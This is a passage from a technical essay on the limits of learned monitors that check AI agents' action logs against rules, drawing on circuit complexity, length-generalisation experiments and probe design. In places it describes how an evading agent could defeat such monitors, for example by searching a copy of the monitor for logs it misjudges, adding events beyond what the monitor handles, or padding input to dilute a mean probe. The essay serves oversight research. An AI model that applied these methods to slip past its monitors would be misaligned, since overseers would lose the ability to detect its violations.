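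*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) considers a compromise in which √*n* layers each process √*n* events at once. Unless the layers can exploit the structure of the rule, each needs its own table. Processing 100 swaps then takes ten layers with ten billion rows each, and processing 10,000 swaps takes a hundred layers with 10¹⁰⁰ rows each.

Theorists exclude solutions such as giant lookup tables by limiting circuit size as well as depth. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, considering only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights.

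Whether the limits matter in practice therefore depends largely on how fast a network must grow as its logs get longer. For the release rule, two layers are enough at any length if the precision grows slowly. For the swap rule, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a network with a fixed number of layers must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the log. Much slower growth is enough if the developer can add layers.

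### Ten doublings for a thousand events, twenty for a million

A transformer can combine rearrangements in pairs, as the NC1 circuit for the swap rule does, which takes 10 rounds for a thousand events and 20 for a million. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses four layers per round plus five more overall, so it needs 45 layers for a thousand events and 85 for a million.

Current models are in this range. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a fairly small open model from Google, has 30 layers, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61, according to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4* (2026). GLM-5.4, a model from November 2026, has 78, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

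| Layers | A model of this depth | Events the construction can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64 |
| 61 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16,384 |
| 78 | GLM-5.4 | 262,144 |

GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, so each token passes through 106 layers. The construction could handle more than 33 million events with 106 separate layers, but it doesn't apply directly to layers that share weights, as the repeated ones do.

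The table shows what a given depth allows, not what these models can do. The construction assumes that every layer can attend to the whole log. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 25 of the 30 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so those layers cannot directly combine stretches of the log that are far apart.

On the other hand, the construction may use more layers than necessary. For the networks that Merrill and Sabharwal trained, which had 6 to 24 layers, the best fit at 95% accuracy was

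> layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8,

which gives 32 layers for a thousand events and 80 for a million. By the same formula, 24 layers can track only about 310 events, so the figure for a million is a long extrapolation.

Trained networks do seem to combine updates roughly in pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations and examined their internal vectors. The number of permutations whose combined effect could be read from a layer grew roughly exponentially with depth, and there was no sign that the models processed the permutations one at a time. Some of the models first computed whether the overall permutation was even or odd, then used pairing to compute the rest.

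A general-purpose model with enough layers won't necessarily use them to combine intermediate results. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models on multi-step questions and found no evidence that they used greater depth for this purpose. Training is a separate obstacle. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each input length.

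Layer count is also a crude measure of depth, since one layer contains many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count the operations along the longest path through the network, where each operation takes at most two numbers. By this count, adding *T* numbers takes log₂ *T* steps. They find that Gemma 3 27B performs at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* operations in sequence before writing its next token, or 11,662 at its maximum length of 131,072 tokens. Combining 131,072 events in pairs takes 17 rounds, each of which needs only a small table. Because 11,662 is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the model could track the swaps, but if it can't, the reason is clearly not a lack of depth.

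The asymptotic limit on the swap rule does not matter for logs of realistic length. Some transformer with 78 layers computes the rule exactly on every log of up to 262,144 events, and nobody has shown that it would fail on a million. The conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1 implies that no single network of fixed depth works at all lengths, but it doesn't give the length at which a particular network must fail.

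### The ceiling of a task

The other objection is about how often an inexact monitor is wrong. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, study the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach. A shallow circuit here is a TC0 circuit. For inputs of length *n* drawn from some distribution, the ceiling is

> the highest probability of a correct answer that any circuit of depth at most *d* and size at most *n*ˢ can reach.

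The circuits may use random bits. Their depth *d* and size *s* must be fixed in advance, because a large enough circuit can look up every correct answer at any single input length. A transformer with logarithmic precision that runs a constant number of forward passes is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for some *d* and *s*, however it was trained. This limit applies to monitors that answer in a single pass, such as Jev, a September 2026 model whose intended uses include guardrails.

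He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality. Each one implies those above it in the table.

| Degree | Condition |
|---|---|
| Inherently serial | No family of shallow circuits is right on every input |
| Average-case serial | On long inputs, the ceiling stays below 100% by at least a fixed margin |
| Maximally serial | On long inputs, the ceiling is practically the accuracy of guessing |

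Their examples are word problems, in which the input is a list of elements of a group and the answer is the product of those elements. The group A₅ consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess at the product is right one time in 60.

Even if a task is inherently serial, as in the circuit-class version of premise 4, a shallow circuit can still be almost perfectly accurate on it. Suppose that nearly all logs contain at most three events that move anything. A shallow circuit can find those events by counting and look up their combined effect in a small table. It would then be right about nearly every log, even if TC0 is smaller than NC1 and the task is therefore inherently serial. A shallow monitor for the swap rule could do equally well if ordinary logs contain very few swaps.

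The word problem for random elements of A₅ is maximally serial if a slightly stronger form of the same conjecture holds. For S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements, the problem is serial but not maximally so, because a shallow circuit can count the odd rearrangements in the input. That count shows whether the answer is even or odd, which rules out half the candidates and limits the circuit's accuracy to 1/60, twice that of guessing.

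A similar result holds for constant-precision transformers and needs no conjecture. A single forward pass is in AC0, the class without majority gates, and Johan Håstad proved that such circuits are barely better than guessing at computing the parity of a long random string. Such a transformer would do no better at deciding whether a lock has been toggled an odd number of times in a long random log.

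### Why random inputs are as hard as the worst ones

The result for A₅ goes back to a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola. A proof by He and colleagues shows how to turn any shallow circuit that does slightly better than chance on random inputs into one that is right on every input.

1. Choose random elements *h*₀, …, *h*ₙ of the group and replace each *g*ᵢ with *h*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹ *g*ᵢ *h*ᵢ.
2. Run the circuit on this disguised input.
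3. Multiply the circuit's answer by *h*₀ on the left and by *h*ₙ⁻¹ on the right.
4. Repeat with new random elements, and record how often each of the 60 possible answers appears.

When we multiply the disguised elements, each *h*ᵢ cancels the *h*ᵢ⁻¹ next to it, except at the two ends, so the product is *h*₀⁻¹(*g*₁⋯*g*ₙ)*h*ₙ. If the circuit was right, step 3 recovers the answer to the original problem. The disguised input is uniformly random whatever the original was, so the circuit has the same chance of being right as it does on a random input.

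The disguise also makes the pattern of errors the same for every input, so the new circuit can have this pattern built in and look for the answer that fits the recorded frequencies. A majority vote would not be enough, because a circuit that is right slightly more than one time in 60 might give some wrong answer more often than the right one. Two answers could both fit only if shifting the pattern by some element of the group left it almost unchanged. A₅ has no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial one, so such a pattern must be nearly flat, with every answer appearing about one time in 60. The original circuit would then have no advantage over guessing, which contradicts the assumption that it has one, so only one answer fits. This argument fails for S₅ because its even rearrangements form a normal subgroup, and a pattern that favours even answers over odd ones can stay the same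 under an even shift.

All the steps have constant depth, and the repetitions can run in parallel. A shallow circuit with even a small advantage over guessing on random inputs would therefore give a shallow circuit that solves the word problem on every input, and TC0 would equal NC1.

Suppose the log is a long series of random even rearrangements, each carried out by four swaps, after which the agent publishes slot one. One in five such logs breaks the swap rule. Miles and Viola's theorem implies that, on long enough logs, a shallow monitor raises the alarm on violations practically no more often than on harmless logs. Its accuracy therefore can't noticeably exceed the 80% it would get by never raising an alarm.

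### Small transformers with and without a chain

He and colleagues tested these predictions on transformers with two, four and eight layers, trained from scratch on random elements of A₅. Some of the networks had to answer in a single pass, and their training data included the correct running product at every position to help them learn. The table shows how far into the input these networks stayed at least 90% accurate.

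| Layers | Elements tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

On inputs longer than this, accuracy on the final product collapsed, at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four. The eight-layer network was still 88.6% accurate at 64 elements. These networks did better than Merrill and Sabharwal's fit would suggest, since it gives only about 31 elements for eight layers, but their experiment required 95% accuracy.

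Networks that wrote down the running product after each element were always right at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced this chain of thought with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing would score 1.7%. Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 71% to 80% with them and no better than chance without them.

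However, a collapse to low accuracy does not show that higher accuracy is impossible. The experiments included another group with 60 elements, A₄ × ℤ₅, for which a shallow circuit can always find the product. On sequences of 128 elements, the networks without a chain of thought were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the sequence and were guessing the rest.

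Training, not a lack of depth, must also explain why four-layer networks that wrote only every second running product did no better than chance. To He and colleagues, this failure suggests that the chain must grow with the input, but this chain already does. Each of its steps has to combine only two new elements, and networks of the same depth could track about 30 in a single pass.

### Erasing the chains of open models

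Three theorems by He and colleagues apply to transformers that write a chain before answering. If the chain is replaced with anything that does not depend on its content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. If a shallow circuit could write chains similar to the model's, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling by at most the difference between the two distributions of chains. Once the chain is complete, a shallow circuit can read off the answer at least as accurately as the model does.

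They then erased the chains of four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. On two years of the AIME, a harder competition, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 69 and 82 points.

Shuffling the sentences in the chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 0.045, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems. That half already contained the correct answer for 38% of the problems, so much of the remaining accuracy probably came from copying.

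Nobody knows how much serial computation these benchmarks require, so the drops in accuracy don't show that the problems are serial. A model that has learned to rely on a chain of thought may fail without one even on an easy task. He and colleagues found this when they tested models on counting marked items, which a shallow circuit can do. On texts of 16 items, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 97% to 17% when filler replaced its chain of thought.

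The same model also could not multiply four elements of A₅ without a chain, although the prompt contained the necessary parts of the multiplication table. Its accuracy was 1%, compared with 62% with the chain. Four elements need only two rounds of pairing, so a depth limit cannot explain this failure. He and colleagues had expected little or no loss on groups with a ceiling of 100%, but the models did just as badly there. What these models have learned to do in one pass limits them much more than their depth does.

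A chain can also make a monitor's job easier. If the agent has to write down the running product after each event, a monitor can check every step in parallel and raise an alarm if any is wrong. This check is shallow even though computing the product from the events alone may not be. It fails if the agent leaves out steps, because the monitor then has to compute them itself.

### What an error-free test establishes

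A developer who doesn't know the ceiling can still measure how often a monitor is wrong. Suppose the monitor judges 30,000 independent logs without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this is

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰.

At *p* = 1/10,000 this probability is almost exactly 5%, and it is lower for larger *p*. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. In general, *N* error-free tests give a bound of about 3/*N*, so a bound of one in a million requires three million error-free logs.

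The bound holds however the monitor works and requires no conjecture about circuits, but it depends on how the developer drew the logs. If the 30,000 logs come from only 300 tasks, and logs from the same task resemble each other, the test may be little more informative than one on 300 independent logs, which would give a bound of about 1%. Testing many monitors on the same logs and keeping one that passes also weakens the result. If 20 monitors each had an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and their errors were independent, about one would pass by luck.

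The test covers only lengths that occur in the sample. The models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained generalised perfectly up to about the length of their training data, but their accuracy dropped steeply beyond that. A monitor could similarly score perfectly on logs of up to 1,000 events and be much less accurate at 1,100. Even when the bound holds, it may not be reassuring. A monitor that reads a million logs a day with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 makes 100 mistakes a day.

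### Rare violations and chosen logs

An overall error rate can hide a high rate of missed violations. If one log in a thousand breaks the rule, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 violations. A monitor that catches all 30 could still miss up to 9.5% of violations, at the same level of confidence. If only one log in 100,000 breaks the rule, the sample has a 74% chance of containing no violations, in which case a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass.

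The developer can construct violations instead of waiting for them. If the monitor catches all 30,000 constructed violations, the bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to its miss rate, but only for violations constructed in the same way. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether real violations resemble the constructed ones, so the developer has to judge that.

An agent trying to avoid detection chooses its logs deliberately. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ logs with 1,000 swaps, so a monitor that is wrong about one in a trillion of them is wrong about 10⁹⁸⁸. A random test will almost never find one of these logs, but an agent that can test logs on a copy of the monitor may search for them more efficiently. The search is easy if the monitor is reliable only on logs with at most three swaps, because the agent can add more.

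The disguise from the proof for A₅ can protect a monitor for the swap rule. Suppose a monitor reports the product of a list of arbitrary rearrangements, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on random lists. After the agent has fixed its log, the developer disguises the log with new random rearrangements, runs the monitor and undoes the disguise. The monitor's input is then a random list whatever the agent did, so its chance of error is 1 in 10,000 on every log of that length, including one that the agent chose to defeat it. Repeating this and taking the most common answer reduces the chance further. But the method requires that every rearrangement can be undone, so it does not apply to the approval rule, where nothing in a log cancels an approval. Even for swaps, the software that applies the disguise has to multiply rearrangements, so it could track the secret without the network.

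## What networks learn, as opposed to what they could represent

Premise 6 is that a network can learn any rule on or below its rung exactly. This is a claim about training by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them a little to reduce the error on a batch of examples. Training can fail to produce an exact monitor in two ways. It may never reach weights that fit the examples, or it may reach weights that fit all of them but give wrong answers on longer logs. Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any in training, and a monitor needs it whenever an agent's log is longer than the logs in the training data.

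### Fifteen tasks and five architectures

Delétang and colleagues tested what networks learn through training. In each task, the network had to turn an input string into an output string, and the task's level in the hierarchy is that of the simplest machine that can do it. Reversing a string, for example, counts as context-free because it requires a stack. The researchers did not train networks to judge whether a string belongs to a language, because nobody has a general method for choosing a finite set of strings outside the language that teaches a network which strings belong.

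The networks trained for up to a million steps on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and were then tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score is the percentage of output symbols that were right, averaged over the test lengths. For each task and architecture, Delétang and colleagues reported the best score from ten random starting points, because they wanted to know whether an architecture could learn a task at all. They counted 90% or more as success. They tested a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, a five-layer transformer, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. The table gives six of the fifteen tasks.

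| Task | Level | Recurrent | LSTM | Stack | Tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Position on a cycle of five | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
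| Sort symbols of five kinds | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing scores 20% on the cycle and sorting tasks and 50% on the others.

The plain, stack and tape networks fit the hierarchy fairly well. The plain network solved all four regular tasks and nothing else. The stack network also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and the tape network solved four of the seven context-sensitive ones. The transformer doesn't fit, because it solved only one regular task, which only requires comparing the first symbol with the last, yet succeeded at sorting, which is classified as context-sensitive. Sorting five kinds of symbols takes only five counters, which is also why the LSTM does well on it.

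Parity is the core of the toggle rule, and duplicating a string is close to the copy rule. None of the tasks resembles the swap rule.

### How much the scores depend on the set-up

The best of ten runs can be far from typical. The transformer averaged 35.7 on sorting, but its best run scored 91.9. On parity, the plain recurrent network averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 14.2, which is what nine perfect runs and one at 55% would give. A developer who trained a single network for the toggle rule might therefore have about a one in ten chance of getting a useless monitor, even with the architecture that suits the rule best.

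The transformer's scores also depend on how it produces its output. In the main experiment, it produced all the output symbols at once. In an appendix, Delétang and colleagues had it generate one symbol at a time, with each symbol fed back as input, as language models do. Its score for sorting fell from 91.9 to 40.4, but its score for duplicating strings rose from 52.8 to 100, so the widely quoted failure on duplication is specific to producing the output all at once.

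In another anomaly, a network with a nondeterministic stack perfectly solved a context-sensitive task, finding the missing symbol in a string that repeats itself, even when the stack had only one cell. Delétang and colleagues conjecture that the network packed several values into that cell.

More training and larger networks did not help the transformer. With 5 to 25 layers and up to ten million training steps, its parity score never rose above 52.0. Delétang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings are the cause. Positions beyond 40 produce internal values that did not occur in training, and the network's activations at length 150 looked completely different from those at length 40.

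A failure in this experiment means that the training procedure did not find suitable weights, and the paper notes that such weights may still exist. The experiment therefore can't support premise 4, which is about every possible setting of the weights. It does count against premise 6 if weights that solve the failed task exist.

### Why training misses parity

A transformer can compute parity by counting the ones in a string, looking up the position whose number equals the count, and reading off whether that position is odd or even. The resulting signal becomes very faint in long strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, credit David Chiang and Peter Cholak with showing in 2022 that layer normalisation overcomes this problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that eight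 layers are enough for a transformer with average hard attention and logarithmic precision to count modulo any prime number. Some transformer can therefore track a toggled lock at every length, a question the TC0 bound left open.

Chiang and Cholak could not get training to find their solution for parity. They noticed that a small change to one weight greatly increased the error. Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is fragile in this way.

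Their proof uses average sensitivity. Take a random string of *n* bits, flip each bit in turn, and count how many of the flips change the answer. The average of this count over all strings is the function's average sensitivity:

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 |
| Majority | Proportional to √*n* |
| Parity | *n* |

The toggle rule is as sensitive as parity on logs that consist of a long series of possible toggles followed by one action. The approval rule is much less sensitive. Its verdict depends only on whether the first approval comes before the first deletion, so in a random log only a few early events matter.

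Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its coordinates, so it magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin first showed that if the weights stay bounded, a transformer can compute parity on longer and longer strings only with more and more magnification. This requires vectors with almost no spread. But a small random change to the weights usually adds some spread, and the magnification collapses. They measured the effect by the sharpness of a solution, which is the average squared change in the output when all the weights move by a tiny random amount. If the two possible answers are 1 and −1, then for long strings

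> sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / *n* − a term that shrinks exponentially with the size of the vectors.

For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. A network that ignored its input and always produced 0, halfway between the two answers, would differ from the correct network by exactly 1. The random change therefore ruins the network on long enough strings, however small the change is. Gradient descent has to find a point whose close neighbours do no better than guessing on those strings, so even a network that lands very close to the exact solution fails at some length.

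Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was far lower and hardly rose for the first bit and majority. On 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped just as the training error fell to zero. Training can thus find parity at a fixed short length, but the range of weights that compute it narrows as the strings get longer.

A chain of thought makes the toggle rule easier to learn, although a single pass could in principle compute it. If the network writes the running result after every bit, the sensitivity of each step no longer grows with length. In the experiments, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

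The theorem applies only to encoders, not the decoders used in language models, and only as string length tends to infinity. It describes the shape of the error landscape but not how training moves across it. It also does not cover recurrent networks, which usually learn parity without trouble.

### Shortcuts

Transformers that do learn parity may not have learned the general rule. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work on one such transformer, whose position-by-position layer had memorised which counts are odd and which are even. A monitor that relies on memorised counts works until the number of toggles exceeds the largest count it has memorised.

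*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* introduced the term shortcut for a solution that reproduces *T* steps of a finite-state machine with far fewer than *T* layers, for example by combining events in pairs. Training finds such solutions, even for products of permutations of five objects. A shortcut can be exact on every input up to length *T*, so it can make no errors on the training data. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), learned shortcuts work at the training lengths but fail on longer inputs.

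Delétang and colleagues examined the transformer that scored 61.9% on the cycle task. The input is a series of steps forward, steps back and pauses on a cycle of five places. The order of the steps does not affect the final position, so a network can count the steps forward and back and take the difference modulo 5. Attention gave the network frequencies instead of counts. In a string of 20 symbols, one extra step forward changes the frequency by 0.05, but in a string of 500 it changes it by only 0.002. In the researchers' plots of the network's last-layer activations, the five possible answers formed separate clusters for short strings, but the clusters merged for long ones.

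### One bit of memory, with glitches

Networks can fail at remembering as well as at counting. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers can learn to remember a single bit. Each input is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must produce the last bit written. The mode rule needs the same memory, with mode switches as writes, attempts to send as reads and unrelated events as ignored instructions.

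The task matters beyond the mode rule because a chain of one-bit memories like this one can simulate the machine for any star-free language, by a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965. A transformer with two layers and one attention head can do the task exactly at any given length.

The training strings had 256 instructions, of which about 10% were writes, 10% were reads and 80% were ignored. On new strings of the same kind, nearly all the transformers made no errors in 26,508 reads. If the reads were independent, a test with no errors would support a bound of about one error in 8,800 reads. But the same transformers made errors on sparse strings, in which 98% of the instructions were ignored, and on dense strings, in which only 10% were. The error rate varied greatly between runs that differed only in their random seed, and even within a single run. A single-layer LSTM, trained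 for 500 steps instead of 10,000, made no errors on these strings in any of 100 runs.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find out what would help.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data | By far the largest reduction; no errors found in 6 of 25 runs |
| Randomly blanking half of the input coordinates during training | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
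| Penalising attention that is spread over many positions | About 10 times fewer |
| Using fixed instead of learned positional encodings | Fewer on dense strings, no clear change on sparse ones |
| More data or more steps of the original kind | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| A larger or smaller network | No consistent effect |

Only broadening the training data eliminated the errors. This is a good remedy if the developer knows in advance which kinds of log are rare in training and common in deployment.

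One cause of the errors is that softmax attention spreads out over long inputs. If all attention scores lie between −*s* and *s*, the largest weight that one of *T* positions can receive is

> e²ˢ / (e²ˢ + *T* − 1).

For *s* = 5, this is 98% at 512 positions, 69% at 10,000 and 2% at a million. Sharper attention doesn't solve the problem, because it can settle on the wrong position. In a one-layer model trained on strings of length 500, attention focused on the latest write early in a longer string, but later shifted to recent symbols that carried no information. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the positional encodings. In their simplified model, the score contains a term proportional to the product of the two positions. Unless the weights cancel this term exactly, which rarely happens with gradient descent, it eventually outweighs the other terms.

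*PaTH Attention* (2025) proposes a different positional encoding and proves that a two-layer transformer using it can do the task almost perfectly. But ordinary transformers could already represent a solution, so only training results can show whether the new encoding removes the glitches.

### Predicting which rules carry over to longer logs

C-RASP, the counting language for softmax transformers, cannot express the mode rule. This may be more than a coincidence. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that transformers generalise to longer inputs on every rule that C-RASP can express, if an idealised procedure replaces gradient descent. For each length *n*, the procedure works as follows:

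1. Consider all transformers that can read up to *n* symbols.
2. Keep those that are right on every input of up to *n*/2 symbols.
3. Choose one whose complexity is as low as possible, or very nearly so.

Complexity here is a total that includes the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on position when it links distant symbols. By the theorem, once *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to *n* symbols, after training on inputs of up to half that length.

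The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many algorithms fall below any given complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once the training data includes that length, step 2 eliminates the algorithm, and after finitely many eliminations only correct ones are left. If the rule has no solution of bounded complexity that works at all lengths, the chosen transformers may keep getting more complex as *n* grows, and the proof no longer applies.

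The approval and release rules are in C-RASP, so the theory predicts that transformers can learn them from short logs. That guarantee does not cover the toggle, swap, mode, scope or copy rules, although positional encodings can extend it to some rules outside C-RASP. Huang and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed the predicted successes and failures across a range of tasks. Majority and parity also fit the pattern. Both are in TC0, but only majority is in C-RASP, and it is the only one of the two that transformers generalize well to longer strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework the most predictive account its authors know of.

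Transformers copy long strings easily, but Huang and colleagues note that those trained on short strings often fail on longer ones if parts of the string repeat. This is likely because the network copies by finding where the last few symbols occurred before and writing whatever came next. If the approved command is "move A to B, move C to D", the symbol after "move" could be A or C. Real commands contain many such repetitions, so a learned monitor for the copy rule would have to handle the harder case. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports the same problem in the largest models and tries positional encodings that treat text as two-dimensional.

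The scope rule shows a similar gap between what some set of weights can compute and what training produces. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, construct transformers for grammars with a fixed depth of nesting, using a number of layers proportional to that depth. Their theorem shows only that such weights exist, but Delétang and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that trained transformers fail on long strings with several types of brackets.

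The guarantee is hard to use in practice because the theorem does not give the training length from which it holds, so a developer cannot tell whether logs of 40, 4,000 or four million events are long enough. Li and Cotterell's transformers failed on equal blocks of a's and b's, which C-RASP can express, but this does not contradict the theorem, because their training strings may have been too short. No experiment of this kind could contradict it, for the same reason. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also describes the guarantee as one of convergence in the limit under an idealised learning model. The work on compression makes some progress by proving a polynomial bound, but it measures a string's length by its compressed size.

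### Recurrent networks on infinite sequences

Recurrent networks come closer to satisfying premise 6. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), Pert, Alrajeh and Russo trained plain recurrent networks on 27 rules for lifts, traffic lights and arbiters, which decide who may use a shared resource. The rules concern infinite sequences, and a typical one requires that every request is eventually granted. The machines for such rules accept a sequence if they visit an accepting state infinitely often.

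To fit an infinite sequence into a finite input, Pert and colleagues used sequences that end in a loop. The network reads the part before the loop, then a separator, then the loop once. This makes the task easier than a monitor's in one respect, because the input specifies the entire future. The experiment tests whether the network can learn a finite-state machine derived from a rule whose own machine has between 3 and 105 states.

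The networks were trained on inputs of up to 64 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 512. On the longer inputs, 23 of the 27 networks were more than 99.9% accurate and two more averaged 99.8%. The number of states did not significantly affect accuracy.

The other two networks scored 81.5% and 76.8%. Both were perfect well beyond the training lengths, then began to fail at lengths of 345 and 300 and dropped to 50%, which is chance. Tests on logs four times as long as the training data would have found nothing wrong. During training, their accuracy on long inputs had been unstable. One reached 100% and then fell to 50%, while the other kept swinging between the two.

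The machines for both of these rules have an accepting state that they never leave once they enter it. Pert and colleagues suspect that the networks gradually forgot having reached it, but have not confirmed this. The machine for the approval rule also has such a state, which it enters at the first approval. A rule that is trivial under every ranking of difficulty could therefore still be hard for a trained recurrent network, which has to remember one fact for the rest of the log. Pert and colleagues trained only one network per rule, so another random seed might have succeeded on these two rules or failed on others. They suggest that such networks could serve as monitors in reinforcement learning.

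### State tracking in large pretrained models

A developer today is more likely to use a pretrained language model as a monitor than to train a small network from scratch. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, tests both kinds of network on a benchmark called StateBench. The benchmark's four levels come from Krohn and Rhodes's theorem that every finite-state machine, star-free or not, can be assembled from one-bit memories and groups, such as counters modulo a prime. In programming terms, the levels differ in how a variable may change, and they match the four regular rules.

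| Permitted change | Example | Matching rule | Open pretrained models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Approval | Good | Good |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Mode | Clearly worse | Good |
| Update from its own value | x = x + 5 | Toggle | Not reliable | Much worse on longer inputs |
| Exchange with another variable | (x, y) = (y, x) | Swap | Complete failure | Near zero on the hardest problems |

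The frontier models were versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT. All four levels are regular, so the Chomsky hierarchy predicts no difference between them, but the finer algebraic ranking correctly predicts their order.

Among the networks trained directly on the benchmark, those with recurrent layers generalised to longer inputs fully on the first three levels and to a limited extent on the fourth, in tests with up to 64,000 changes of state. The transformers did not learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. They also failed to generalise on the first, although Li and Cotterell's best transformers had generalised on rules of this kind.

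Recurrent networks whose update matrices have no negative eigenvalues succeeded on the third level, which earlier theory seemed to rule out. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such networks cannot compute parity, but their proof assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network of this type in which rounding makes the state alternate, so it can recognise strings of even length. This weakens the argument that models such as Qwen3-Next cannot track toggles in their recurrent layers, though a monitor that depends on rounding errors might stop working on hardware that rounds differently.

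The form of the training data also affects what networks learn. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues turned sequences of permutations into transcripts of a programming session, in which print commands occasionally reveal the current state. Linear recurrent networks with a sufficiently expressive update learned to track the permutations through ordinary next-word prediction on these transcripts, while transformers still failed.

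Pretrained models can also write out their reasoning, which in theory lets them compute the swap rule. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 swaps between rooms. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one. The models usually read a single event correctly, so the difficulty is in combining the events. The three perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that fails on 45% of such documents would still solve all five about one time in twenty.

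Models do much better when the text resembles a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters on identifying an object's location at a given point in a narrative, and found that they can outperform people. If each new location appears outright in the story, the latest one is the answer, just as the latest switch determines the answer under the mode rule. A log of swaps does not include the secret's location, so a good score on stories is weak evidence of how well the same model would monitor the swap rule.

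## Which parts of a monitor to give to a network

Premise 5, that a learned monitor is inexact for any rule above its network's rung, assumes that one network reads the raw log and produces the verdict alone. Some monitors work this way, but a developer can also split the job between a network and an ordinary program. Networks are good at recognising what each event is, for instance that a certain shell command deletes a file, and the program can then combine the events according to the rule without error.

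### What a probe can compute

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the vectors the model already computes at each token, so it adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Each design scores every token, combines the scores into one number and compares that number with a threshold.

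A mean probe averages the token scores, so it detects a proportion. Suppose harmful tokens score 1, all others score 0, and the threshold is 1%. A harmful request of 100 tokens triggers the alarm in an input of 5,000 tokens, where it makes up 2%, but not in an input of 900,000, where it makes up about 0.01%. An attacker can therefore avoid the alarm by adding harmless text. Averaging is also a poor fit for safety properties, because later text in a log can bring the average back down even though it can't undo a violation.

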